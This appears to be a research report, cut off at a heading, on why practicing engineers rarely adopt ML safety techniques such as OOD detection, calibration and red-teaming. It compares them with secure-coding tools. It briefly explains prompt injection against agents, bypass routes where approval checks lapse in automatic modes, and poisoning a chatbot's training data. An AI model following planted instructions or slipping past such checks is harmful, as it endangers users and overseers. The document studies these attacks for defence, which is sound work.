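# Why safety techniques from research rarely reach practicing machine learning engineers

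## The techniques, the engineers and the comparison with secure coding

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer, and they can fail in ways their makers did not foresee. In response, researchers have developed many safety techniques, which are methods to prevent, detect or limit harmful failures. Three of the best known are out-of-distribution detection, calibration and red-teaming. Practitioners, who build, deploy or maintain these systems at work, use some techniques widely, some in name only and some hardly at all. Software security had the same problem earlier, when companies sold tools for finding dangerous errors in code for years but many developers did not use them. Researchers have studied why for about two decades, and their findings are a reasonable starting point for understanding the problem in machine learning.

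An X-ray of a four-month-old girl shows this kind of failure. Her chest was normal, but Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that marks suspected disease on chest X-rays, marked her thymus as a nodule and as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid, as in pneumonia). It gave an abnormality score of 88%, where anything above 15% counts as a finding. The thymus is a gland behind the breastbone that is large in infants, where it appears as a broad shadow on X-rays, and shrinks later in childhood. The program was trained on adults' X-rays and approved only for adults. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 18 or under at a South Korean hospital. The program flagged 433 of them, including 171 in which a paediatric radiologist saw nothing wrong. Leaving aside enlarged hearts, which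 doctors judge by a different standard in infants, 81.5% of the patients it got wrong were two years old or younger.

These errors arose in a retrospective test and did not affect anyone's care. The hospital used the program every day, but Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, describe a setup that ran it only on patients over 18. The weakness is still general. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies that tested adult-trained programs on children, and 18 of them reported worse performance.

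Methods for catching unsuitable images already existed. *FRODO* (Çallı, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) had shown how to make an X-ray classifier reject images unlike those it was trained on, without extra training data. Given one ordinary chest X-ray and one image of the wrong body part or orientation, the method ranked the unsuitable image as more unusual about 99 times in 100. Children's chest X-rays are harder to detect because a teenager's looks much like an adult's. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, set a detector's limits using only adults' images. The detector flagged 89% of the children's X-rays and wrongly flagged 11% of the adults'.

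### What the three techniques do

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, whatever input it receives. According to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), photographs of the outside of the eye, and even chest X-rays, can accidentally end up in software built for retinal images, and the software may still return a probability of disease. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that seem to come from a different source or kind than the training data, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute, since models are often highly confident and entirely wrong about unfamiliar data. This problem is the starting point of *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for OOD detectors in medical imaging. A flag means only that the input looks unusual,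 so the model may still be right about a flagged input or wrong about one that wasn't flagged.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it assigns 90% confidence to each of its answers on a thousand X-rays, about 900 should be correct. Many models are overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their scores imply. A common fix is to rescale the scores after training, which leaves the answers unchanged. Calibration matters when people act on the scores, for instance by accepting confident answers and sending doubtful ones to a colleague. A model that is well calibrated on familiar data may not be on unfamiliar data, so engineers still have reason to want OOD detection.

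In red-teaming, people or other programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. Testers might look for wordings that get a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon, or feed images of infants to the X-ray software. Red-teaming produces a list of failures, which somebody must then fix to make the system safer.

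### Three groups of engineers

What engineers can do with these techniques depends on which parts of the system they can access. Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, can access all of it. They can change a model's weights, the numbers set during training, by retraining it. They also control the thresholds at which a score triggers an action, the prompts (standing instructions) that a language model receives, and the guardrails, which are filters outside the model that check its inputs or outputs. They decide how much of this others can see.

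In-house teams train models for their own organisation. They can change the weights and everything around them too, but usually with far fewer people. The radiology AI team at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, is a well-equipped example. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 algorithms built in-house are in clinical use there, and that together they run more than 10,000 times in an average week. Even this team, which dates from 2019, began monitoring its algorithms in earnest only in the spring of 2024.

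Downstream developers build products on a model that another organisation trained. They write prompts, add guardrails and set thresholds on any scores the supplier returns, but they cannot change the weights unless the supplier releases them. A hospital that buys X-ray software is in a similar position, though changing the threshold alone can affect the results considerably. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) ran the Lunit program on X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Freiburg, Germany. The program raised 134 false alarms at the vendor's threshold of 15, and their figures imply about 58 at 44.5, the value that suited the children best. However, at the higher threshold the program missed 40 of the 200 children with disease instead of 25. They chose the new threshold on the same children they tested it on, so another hospital would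 probably see a smaller gain.

Access limits the choice of technique as well. FRODO uses the activity of the classifier's inner layers, which a developer can't see if they receive only the model's final answer over the internet. The detector that Zamzmi and colleagues built doesn't need those layers, but it does need a good sample of the kind of data the model was trained on, which someone who buys the model may not have. Calibration requires access to the model's confidence scores. Anyone who can send inputs to a model can red-team it, but a downstream developer who finds a weakness can often only add filters to work around it.

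Most early studies of practitioners drew on large technology companies and universities. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, most of them at startups and small companies, with a few from listed firms and one from a city government. The interviews predate the spread of general-purpose chatbots and are best read as history. Two language-learning startups, for example, were building their own translation models because Google's service cost too much; a similar firm today would probably rent a general-purpose model. The sample was small and came partly through personal contacts, so we can't tell from it how common anything was. But the interviews describe in some detail how people coped with overconfidence without the published methods.

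Interviewees focused on how people would use a model's predictions rather than on calibrating the model. A healthcare startup taught its customers how to read its scores, including that 100% did not mean certainty. A pet-care company worked with designers on ways to present uncertainty. Several firms had people check low-confidence predictions, but an overconfident model's worst errors never reach the checker. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes deployed vision systems that still have this problem because they accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors go unnoticed. Other interviewees trusted the doctor or the customer to overrule a bad answer. This troubled Hopkins and Booth because earlier experiments had shown people deferring to a model even when they would have done better alone. Firms that relied on other companies' models also complained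 that they could not inspect them when something broke, and one real-estate company stopped using such models for this reason.

### What counts as adoption

Asking engineers whether they use a safety technique is imprecise, because they can honestly say yes at several different stages. An engineer may first hear of the technique, then try it, and later run it in production. The technique should count as adopted only when someone regularly acts on the results.

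The pet-care company in the 2021 interviews got as far as trying a technique. It built in LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, and found that the explanations did not help its users. The Mayo team's monitoring reached the final stage. One week the number of runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in brain scans fell to zero. The team noticed, asked the scanner staff, learned that the scans now carried a different label, and corrected the rules that route images to the algorithm. If the alert had gone to an inbox nobody read, the monitoring would still have been running, but it would not have led to the correction.

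That last gap is easy to overlook. At the South Korean hospital, the X-ray program ran on every adult chest image, yet doctors outside radiology told Shin and colleagues that they looked at its results for only about 46% of the chest X-rays they used. The program is a diagnostic aid, not a safety technique, but a safeguard's results can go unread in the same way. The upper rungs also apply only to systems already in use. Ten of the people interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* did not monitor their AI because many of their projects were still in early validation, so it would be wrong to count them as laggards.

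So when engineers don't use a safety technique, we need to find out why. Sometimes the harm it would prevent in their setting outweighs its drawbacks, but a barrier such as ignorance or lack of money keeps them from using it. In other cases they are right not to use it, because it doesn't work in their setting or its drawbacks outweigh the harm it would prevent.

One of the startups that Hopkins and Booth describe had a model that learned from videos of dogs. Each time the engineers retrained it on a larger collection, its performance dropped in places they could not predict. Large companies commonly deal with this by training the same model several times and keeping the best version. The startup's director of engineering knew about this method but could not afford it.

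For justified non-adoption, go back to the infants' X-rays and suppose that the Korean hospital considered buying an OOD detector to keep children's images away from the adult program. It handled about 6,850 adult chest X-rays a month. A detector as accurate as the one that Zamzmi and colleagues tested would wrongly flag around 750 of them, and someone would have to look at each. It would also miss a tenth of the children. The hospital's existing rule, which runs the program only on patients over 18, does the job better and costs next to nothing. The hospital would be right to say no, at least for this purpose. (An age rule does nothing about a sideways image or a stray knee, and there a detector might well earn its keep.)

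Cost was a factor in both cases, but money would have solved the startup's problem, whereas the hospital should refuse the detector even if it were free. Training, funding or better software can remove a barrier like the startup's, but pressing engineers to adopt a technique they are right to refuse wastes their time and probably makes them slower to listen when the next technique is a good one.

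### Why secure coding is the comparison

Static analysis tools read source code without running it and warn of likely errors, such as writing past the end of reserved memory. Attackers exploit such errors. By the mid-2000s, companies could buy several of these tools and download others for free. Developers who spoke to researchers generally agreed that the tools were worth having, but many did not use them.

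Secure coding is an instructive case because developers had tools they approved of but often did not use. Researchers studied why through interviews, surveys and records of what developers actually did. Machine learning has no equally old body of evidence about its own safety techniques. An important similarity is that engineers in both fields do extra work now to prevent a failure that may never happen, and that may hurt somebody else if it does. But the fields may differ in how well their techniques work. Static analysis finds real errors despite its flaws, while it is an open question whether some machine learning techniques work well enough to be worth the effort.

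Research on secure coding suggests four possible causes: lack of awareness, poor usability, weak incentives and inadequate tooling. An engineer may never have learned that a technique exists or that it applies to their system. Engineers who know a technique well may still be unable to apply it correctly or understand its results. Developers interviewed about static analysis, for example, complained of long lists of false alarms. The person who would do the work may also gain nothing from it, because the harm falls on others or because nobody gets credit for preventing an accident. Finally, the software that engineers already use may lack the technique or leave it switched off by default, so every team has to build it or find it for itself.

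## How far safety techniques have spread

Nobody keeps a reliable count of how many engineers use safety techniques. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics on the field, there are no standardised data for tracking progress over time in fairness, privacy and explainability. The evidence comes from scattered interviews, surveys and studies of published code.

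This evidence suggests that some safety techniques rarely reach practicing engineers, while others do so more often. For example, most popular open-source AI agents can require permission before a risky action, but very few come with tests of whether a malicious web page could take them over. The evidence also covers different stages of adoption, and some of it shows only that engineers have heard of a technique or that their company requires it.

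### Knowing the tools and trying them

The largest body of research is on responsible AI, which covers fairness, explanation, privacy, safety and related concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of how people in industry do this work. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from practitioners, which excluded papers that only proposed a new tool.

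According to the review, studies from before 2022 consistently found that few practitioners knew the free toolkits for checking a model's fairness or explaining its predictions, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. Researchers often brought a tool to the session that many participants had never heard of. In studies published since 2023, many participants were already using such toolkits, and some had adapted them to their own work. The tools that engineers now customise for their users include LIME, the explanation method that the pet-care company found unhelpful.

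Fairness testing spread in a similar way. In the early studies, it depended on individual enthusiasts or on a public incident that forced a company to respond. Later studies describe in-house procedures and some developers who test out of habit. So some teams have gone from not knowing about these tools to using them regularly within a few years.

It is harder to know how many teams use these techniques. Of the 161 papers in the review, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. An interviewer can find out why an engineer gave up on a tool, which a questionnaire would probably miss. But researchers usually pick interviewees who have something to say about the subject, so the share of interviewees who use a tool can't be used to estimate the share of all engineers who do. Only 28 papers included a survey. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work,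 and two ran controlled experiments, so nearly everything in the review relies on what practitioners said about themselves.

The participants may also have changed. Companies created specialist posts in responsible AI during these years, and a researcher who interviews a fairness specialist will hear more about fairness toolkits. Vaast, whose work the review covers, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This change in attitudes doesn't show that anyone used a tool more often, but it fits the trend, which appears in enough separate studies that it is probably real.

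The trend may not extend to every kind of engineer or technique. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia, and most concerned older predictive models rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues say that frontier labs need more study. They trace the spread of toolkits for fairness and explanation, so we can't assume that OOD detection or calibration has spread in the same way. Use can also be superficial. More than 120 of the papers report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work, and practitioners in several feared that their checks had become box-ticking.

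Engineers may also use a technique without calling it by name. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) lists ten kinds of activity that practitioners use to evaluate products built on large language models. One is the "vibe check", an informal session in which people try out the system before they measure anything. Some practitioners described "hammering" the system to see what errors came up. That is close to red-teaming, but they might well answer no if a survey asked whether they red-team, while another company might answer yes based on a single afternoon's session.

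### What companies require

Executives are easier to survey in large numbers than engineers, but they are further from the work. In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) surveyed senior executives at 1,000 companies with annual revenue of at least $499 million in February and March 2024. They gave each company two scores out of 100. The organisational score covered policies, responsibilities and training. The operational score covered measures applied to the AI systems, including red-teaming and confidence scores for model outputs.

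Nine per cent of the companies reached the top level on the organisational score, 0.8% on the operational score, and none on both. This gap looks like decoupling, where an organisation has a formal policy that does not change its practice, but part of it comes from the scoring. An unfinished policy earned 25, 50 or 75 points. A technical measure earned 100 points if it was fully in place and none otherwise, so a company halfway through introducing every measure would have had an operational score of zero.

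The average operational score was about 35, meaning that the typical company reported having fully introduced roughly a third of the measures it was asked about. The survey asked only about risks that the company itself had called relevant.

Even "fully" describes a rule more than a practice, because companies earned those points by answering that they require the measure for all their relevant AI systems. An executive may know about the requirement without knowing whether engineers meet it, and has some reason to make the company look good. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this bias and tried to reduce it by keeping answers anonymous, among other precautions, but they did not inspect the companies' systems.

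Responsible AI policies have become more common since then. The share of businesses without one fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Companies' practices seem to have developed more slowly. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the average score for how well developed these practices are rose only from 2 to 2.3 on a four-point scale. At level 2 a company is still working the practices into its organisation, and at level 3 it has everything necessary in place. Both sets of figures come from the 2026 AI Index.

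Company policies don't show how widely engineers use a safety technique. An engineer may never have heard of a technique their employer requires, and a team elsewhere may use it every day without a policy.

### What engineers build and run

In *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, Zimelewicz, Alves and colleagues (2024) surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries. The survey ran from January to April 2022, before general-purpose chatbots became common. They asked what percentage of machine learning projects in production had their models monitored, meaning that people or software watch the deployed system for changes in its inputs, outputs or performance.

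A third of respondents estimated that fewer than 20% of projects were monitored, and another 21% put the share between 20% and 40%. Only 19% thought it was at least 80%. Using the midpoint of each range, the average estimate was about 42%. So monitoring was far from universal in 2022, but "rarely" is too strong a word for it.

Survey respondents also reported what they monitored. About 63% chose inputs and outputs, 62% chose outputs and decisions, 28% chose explanations of the model's output, and 13% chose fairness. Neither OOD detection nor calibration was among the main answers. Monitoring inputs is the closest answer to OOD detection, but a team that only recorded its inputs, with no detector, could have chosen it too. The survey did not establish whether anyone acted on the monitoring results.

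These percentages are rougher than they look. The researchers recruited through partner companies and social media, and of the 175 people who gave a country, 72 were in Brazil and two in the United States. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.8% to 33.3% for the share of respondents who put monitoring below 20%, but even a random sample of 160 answers would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The published interval seems to measure how precisely the researchers' computer simulation settled on an average, not how well the sample represents practitioners.

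Published code can be checked without relying on anyone's memory. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or using a web browser. All were on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and each had at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. The sample dates from May 2026.

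Reviewers first read each project's documentation to learn what the agent did and what permissions it assumed. They then went through the project's code, settings and tests, recording the agent's capabilities, such as access to a web browser, separately from its safeguards, such as a list of forbidden sites. Reviewers had to support every label with evidence from the project's files. Automated searches and a language model helped find candidates, which the reviewers checked by hand.

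The table shows how many projects had a capability that calls for protection, and how many of those had a matching safeguard.

| What the agent can do | Projects | Safeguard | Share of those projects with it |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Run commands on the computer | 148 | Approval or authorisation | 93% |
| Run commands on the computer | 148 | Sandbox, a closed-off area that limits damage | 70% |
| Read or write files | 153 | Sandbox | 70% |
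| Use passwords or access keys | 155 | Controls that keep them out of logs and outputs | 64% |
| Use plugins | 144 | Explicit registration of plugins | 73% |
| Control a web browser | 119 | Limits on the sites and data it may use | 73% |

These safeguards are safety techniques too, and they are clearly not rare among practicing engineers. Many of them are familiar from ordinary software, which requested permission and ran in sandboxes long before language models existed.

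Ordinary software tests were common, with 87% of the projects having them, and 61% had tests aimed at safety or security. But only eight projects, or 5%, had tests that deliberately attacked the agent, for instance by prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page or file, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. An agent that can read email and run commands could do real damage if it followed such an instruction.

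A looser definition, which counts any evaluation, benchmark or exercise resembling red-teaming, gives a much higher figure of half the projects. It includes simulated attacks on an agent's approval rules, but also data for measuring how well an agent searches the web. The lower figure, which suggests that red-teaming is rare among these projects, is probably the better guide, because a benchmark of ordinary performance isn't an attack.

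Browser Use is a popular tool that lets a model operate a web browser. Its developers test that the agent can't open forbidden sites, even through misleading addresses that might slip past the check, and that the software removes password fields from its record of a page. But Dai and colleagues found no test in which a page contains instructions aimed at the agent. They report that 97.8% of the projects exposed to this kind of attack lacked such a test, apparently 44 of the 45 projects in which they had traced a route from untrusted material to an action.

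Safeguards sometimes covered only one mode of operation. In 123 projects, the reviewers saw a possible way around a check through another mode. For example, an agent might ask before running a command when a person is typing to it, but run the same command without asking in an automatic mode. Dai and colleagues did not confirm that an attacker could exploit these routes, so they treat them as places that need review.

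If a safeguard is in the code, somebody has built it and not just heard of it, but people may not leave it switched on and it may not work. The absence of a test is even weaker evidence, because Google and OpenAI, which both have agents in the sample, may do red-teaming in private that doesn't appear in the public files. Filters that a model's supplier runs on its own servers wouldn't appear there either. The sample also leans towards coding and browser agents, and the researchers didn't measure how often two reviewers would independently give the same label.

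### Acting on the results

The best evidence of full adoption is for a simple safeguard, having a person check the output. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers between April and November 2025. From 306 survey responses, they picked out 86 about agents in production or pilot use. Most of the interviewed teams were downstream developers in this report's sense, since 14 of the 20 used another company's model without retraining it.

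Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluated their agent, 74% relied on people to check its output. Half used a second language model as a judge, usually alongside human review, and 42% used fixed rules. In 68% of the 60 systems for which developers gave a figure, the agent took no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. One interviewed team's agent suggests fixes for failing computer systems, and an engineer has to approve each suggestion before it takes effect. This safeguard is in regular use, and the engineer's decision determines what the system does next.

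Some teams had also found a way to catch confident mistakes. The team behind an agent that prepares insurance approvals for doctors has a second model score its confidence in each answer. Experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Several of the firms Hopkins and Booth interviewed checked only the low-scoring answers. A random sample won't catch every confident error, but it lets the team estimate how common they are.

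People who are supposed to check results may not look carefully, or at all, as with the X-ray results that went unread at the South Korean hospital. Pan and colleagues recorded that people were part of the process, but their survey could not establish how closely they read. They recruited participants partly through their own professional networks and events at Berkeley, and warn against treating their percentages as fixed rates. The ten-step limit may already have loosened.

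More formal methods were less common among the same teams. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known right answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring or comparing versions in live use. Interviewees put correctness ahead of security, and often made their systems secure through design, for example by letting an agent read data but not change it. A restriction like that can make a more elaborate technique unnecessary, so not using one isn't always a failing.

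Often no one knows whether a more elaborate technique would have helped. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring. It found that software now does much of the monitoring and alerting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in a live system. For generative AI, the evidence consists largely of vendors' own claims. An engineer deciding whether to adopt a monitoring tool will therefore find little evidence of how well such tools work in production.

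## Awareness: whether engineers learn that a technique exists

Engineers can't evaluate a safety technique until they have heard of it, and many who hear of one never use it. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the communication scholar Everett Rogers (2003) treats learning of a new idea and deciding in its favour as separate steps. He argues that mass media are the fastest way to tell people that an idea exists, but that conversations with people like themselves do more to persuade them. Few people judge a new idea by scientific studies, and most rely on what they hear from others who have tried it.

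One of his examples is a campaign to get people in a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water. Over two years a health worker visited every home several times and persuaded 11 of about 200 families. The rest had heard about boiling water, but by local custom only sick people drank it boiled, and her explanation about germs too small to see made little sense to them.

Rogers argues that five attributes of new ideas, as potential users see them, explain much of the difference in how fast the ideas spread. Security tools, which help developers find and fix weaknesses in code, illustrate each attribute. The examples come from interviews with 42 professional developers, which *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) summarises and builds on.

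Relative advantage is how much better an innovation seems than what people already do. Some developers thought security tools were too expensive or time-consuming to be worth using. Compatibility is how well an innovation fits people's values, experience and needs. Developers whose software was open only to trusted, logged-in users saw no need for a tool that looks for ways to break in. This fits Rogers's definition of compatibility, although Witschey and colleagues had no such category and treated it as a lack of concern about security. Complexity is how hard an innovation seems to understand and use, and one developer avoided a tool whose interface made simple tasks "a nightmare". Trialability is how easily people can try an innovation on a small scale first. Some developers never tried a tool because installing and configuring it took too long.

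Observability is how easily other people can see the results. Rogers mentions that solar water heaters in California tend to cluster, with three or four on one block and none on many others. A security tool usually runs on one developer's machine or on a server, where the person at the next desk may never notice it.

Rogers also accepts that some people are right not to adopt a new idea. Tomato-picking machines, for example, suited large farms in California but cost too much for small ones.

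### What predicts the use of security tools

In 2014 developers announced a dangerous error in the X server, part of the software that draws windows on many Linux and Unix computers. A font file with an overlong piece of text could overwrite memory and, on some systems, let an ordinary user take full control. Cppcheck, a free static analysis tool, had found the error, which dated from 1991. Several older tools could have found it too. Witschey and colleagues use the case to ask why nobody had run such a tool for 23 years.

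The 42 interviews suggested many possible reasons why developers do or don't use security tools. For example, every developer whose employer required the tools used them, and the developers who never looked for information about new tools used none. But the researchers could not tell from interviews which reasons mattered most, so they ran a survey.

They first surveyed developers at 14 companies. Of the 194 who said how often they used security tools, 130 never or almost never did, and only 16 usually did. To hear from more users, the researchers then advertised the survey on five mailing lists for security tool users and offered gift cards. They discarded 313 responses completed in under five minutes because there were signs that programs had filled in many of the forms. Of the remaining 61 respondents, 59 used security tools at least occasionally.

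The company survey asked about 70 factors that might affect use, and 39 of them correlated with how often people used the tools. Witschey and colleagues then asked the mailing lists about those 39, combined the answers from both groups, and calculated an odds ratio for each factor. An odds ratio of 4.46 means that each step up a five-point scale of agreement with a statement multiplied the odds of using security tools by 4.46. If a developer who neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement had a 50% chance of using them, one who agreed would have a chance of about 82%.

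| What the developer agreed with | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 |
| I actively look for information about them | 3.70 |
| I often learn about them from blogs and technical websites | 2.84 |
| My organisation often holds training on them | 2.65 |
| I often learn about them from other developers | 2.44 |
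| I often learn about them from managers | 2.41 |
| I learned about them at university | 2.08 |
| Security is very important for the software I work on | 1.49 |

The best predictor of whether developers used security tools was having seen other people use them. Working on software that needed to be secure made surprisingly little difference. Emerson Murphy-Hill, who led the research, told Dark Reading that watching a colleague use a tool is a better testimonial than a recommendation from outside (*What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools -- Or Not*, 2015).

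The order of the factors is less certain than it appears in the table. Subscribers to a mailing list about a security tool are likely to use it, read about it and know what other users do with it. Adding them to a sample of mostly non-users could make the links between these factors and use look stronger than they are among ordinary developers. The mixing doesn't fully explain the links, because all 39 factors were associated with use in the companies alone, but it may have changed their size.

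The survey also can't show what caused what. People who used security tools were more likely to say that the tools' inner workings were complex (odds ratio 1.88). They probably learned this by using the tools, since people rarely adopt a tool because it is complicated. Likewise, developers who have started scanning their code may begin to notice who else does. Still, the interviews suggest that colleagues have some influence. Developers seldom learned about tools from one another, but it was an effective way to spread them when it happened.

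Seeing a tool in use may matter more for security tools than for most software because their benefit is hard to see. Witschey and colleagues write that the payoff tends to be "a non-event". A farmer who plants better seed can compare the harvest with a neighbour's, but a developer who fixes a memory error almost never learns whether anyone would have exploited it. A year without a break-in looks the same whether the tool stopped an attack or nobody tried one.

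Other kinds of prevention have the same problem. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010), a review of campaigns for preventive behaviour, lists burglar alarms and flood insurance among the things people are particularly hard to persuade to adopt. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, attributes the slow spread partly to people having to act now for a later reward. An engineer can't show a colleague the attacks that a tool prevented, but can show the errors it found and how little time it took to run.

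The benefits of some machine learning techniques are easier to see than those of others. When the Mayo Clinic team's monitoring showed that an algorithm had stopped running, staff could see both the fault and the repair. But if an out-of-distribution detector keeps a child's X-ray away from a program meant for adults, nobody sees the false finding the program would have reported.

### How data scientists hear about attacks

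The most detailed study of awareness in machine learning concerns adversarial machine learning, a field that covers attacks on models through crafted inputs or corrupted training data, and defences against them. Attackers have used such methods to get past the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, and impersonate its customers. For *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 people who built predictive models or prepared data for them, to find out why so few companies defend against these attacks.

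Mink and colleagues advertised their interviews as paid work on Upwork, a website for freelancers, without mentioning security or privacy, because an invitation to talk about security would have attracted people who already cared about it. They first asked participants about their training, how they kept up with the field and what they were working on, to see whether security came up. They asked about adversarial machine learning only later. They asked those who said they knew the term to explain it, and some were thinking of generative adversarial networks, a method for producing artificial images and other data.

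Nearly half of the 21 participants Mink and colleagues studied did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. They had between one and 14 years of experience and worked on problems ranging from house prices to speech recognition. The researchers chose them for variety, so "nearly half" is not an estimate for the profession. Freelancers may also have less access to training and specialist colleagues than permanent staff at a large company.

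The participants said they learned mostly what their work demanded, because the field produces more than anyone can follow. Only one, a data scientist at a defence contractor, remembered a project that took such attacks into account. Clients and managers set the requirements for many of the others, and participants doubted that these people had heard of the attacks either. Even the defence contractor's team had to convince its data suppliers that the danger was real.

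Several participants had learned everything they knew about security from compulsory courses on passwords, phishing and file permissions. Some had taken more specialised courses to satisfy clients or regulators, but nobody had come across attacks on models in any course. Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate covering such attacks that a client could require.

Three of the 21 had learned about the subject in university courses. All three could name at least one threat, but none could describe a specific defence. None of the 21 had learned about the subject from online courses, which are an important source for people without a technical degree.

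That left research papers as the main source of detail, and participants struggled with them. One said they didn't have time to keep up. Another had to read a paper three or four times because it started at a high level and never explained what the idea was for. The defence contractor's data scientist guessed that only one practitioner in ten could read such papers.

Podcasts, blogs and social media were much easier to follow, and several participants had encountered the subject only there. One had heard a podcast about people fooling image detectors and said they would never have known about it otherwise. But these sources mostly covered attacks, with little about how to stop them. With other subjects, participants often started from a blog post and went on to study the details, but none reported doing so with this one.

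Participants relied on colleagues to recommend courses and papers and to help them understand difficult ones, so colleagues might also have told them about security techniques. But only the defence contractor's data scientist worked with people who specialised in the security of machine learning. Most of the data scientists therefore had no colleague they could watch using security tools, and seeing a colleague use a tool may be what most encourages developers to try it. Companies held lunchtime talks and programming competitions, but no participant could recall a security team taking part.

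Many participants had also not looked into security, because they thought it had nothing to do with their work. One said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields." Others worried about data leaks but had never considered that a trained model could leak data too. After the interviewers explained the attacks, some participants wanted to learn more, while others still thought dealing with them was somebody else's job.

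Partial knowledge could be as unhelpful as none. One participant's company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet. The participant knew that an attacker could craft an input to fool a model, but thought their own system was safe because the attacker would first have to break deep into the company's systems. In fact, an outsider can work out such inputs by sending queries and studying the answers.

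Better-informed engineers would not necessarily have used more defences. Mink and colleagues explain that many of the early defences fail once an attacker knows about them and adapts. Later ones have mathematical guarantees but often make the model less accurate, which one participant said a bank would never accept. Some participants forecast sales from their clients' own records, and outsiders probably have few opportunities to attack such a model. Not knowing about the attacks may have done these participants very little harm.

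### Whether the ignorance is general

The lack of knowledge was not peculiar to freelancers. According to Mink and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2020) had earlier interviewed the heads of security and machine learning teams and found that most organisations had no tools for protecting their models and wanted guidance. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, put the number of organisations at 28 and add that most of the machine learning engineers and most of the staff who respond to attacks lacked the skills to secure these systems.

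Kakkad and colleagues ran a short survey of 12 professionals, recruiting some through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. The study is therefore little evidence of what engineers know in 2026, despite its publication date. Nine of the 12 had worked in security, so the group was also much more likely to know about attacks than the people in the Upwork interviews.

The researchers tested whether people's backgrounds were related to their concern about attacks on models. Concern was related to education in security (p = 0.017) and work experience in security (p = 0.035). (A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if no link exists.) The values for education in machine learning (p = 0.101) and work experience in machine learning (p = 0.056) were above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that a background in machine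 learning shows no correlation with concern.

Twelve people are too few to support that conclusion. Ten had worked in machine learning, which leaves two for comparison, and a value of 0.056 is barely different from one just under the cut-off. The link with security experience is more believable, mainly because it fits what Mink and colleagues heard from people who had never worked with a security team.

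Seven of the 12 said they kept up with security news, most often through X and LinkedIn. Others mentioned blogs, online courses and news sites, and one read the proceedings of a research conference on secure machine learning. These are much the same sources as in the earlier interviews, though people with a background in security presumably get more from them.

For a second study, Kakkad and colleagues recruited 15 students who were keen on security or on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately weak systems to find hidden text. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from such contests, and one had learned about adversarial machine learning. The students then tried two new challenges. In one, they had to corrupt a bakery chatbot's training data until the chatbot misclassified a cookie. Afterwards, more of the students saw a connection between machine learning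 and security. The researchers did not test whether this changed how anyone built a model.

Awareness can grow quickly, as it did with the fairness toolkits in the review of 161 studies. Awareness of adversarial machine learning may therefore already be higher than the studies of it found. Those studies also deal mostly with older kinds of model, so we can't use them to estimate how many of today's downstream developers know about prompt injection.

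### Knowing a method and not using it

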